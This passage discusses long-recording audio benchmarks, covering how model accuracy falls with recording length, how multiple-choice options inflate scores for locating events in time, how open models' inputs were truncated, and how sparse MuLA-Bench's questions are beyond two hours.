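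Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost 8.9 points of accuracy between the shortest and longest recordings, and the text model reading a transcript lost 11.4. The large number of audio vectors therefore can't be the only reason that accuracy falls with length. Multiple-choice options also make models look better at locating events in time than they are. When Huang and colleagues removed the options, the closed models' accuracy at this task roughly halved, because a model can often recognise a correct time that it couldn't have produced.

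Open models reach their limits on much shorter recordings. Huang and colleagues cut the input at 30 minutes for Audio Flamingo Next and 80 minutes for Qwen3-Omni, so these models did not receive the audio needed to answer some questions. *MuLA-Bench* cut Qwen3-Omni's input at 40 minutes, so the maximum length depends on how a tester runs the model.

None of the three long-recording tests uses more than three hours of input, so they don't measure performance on ten-hour recordings. *MuLA-Bench* has only 47 questions whose evidence begins after the second hour, and on those the eight models averaged 49.0% for finding facts and 15.0% for order and clock times.
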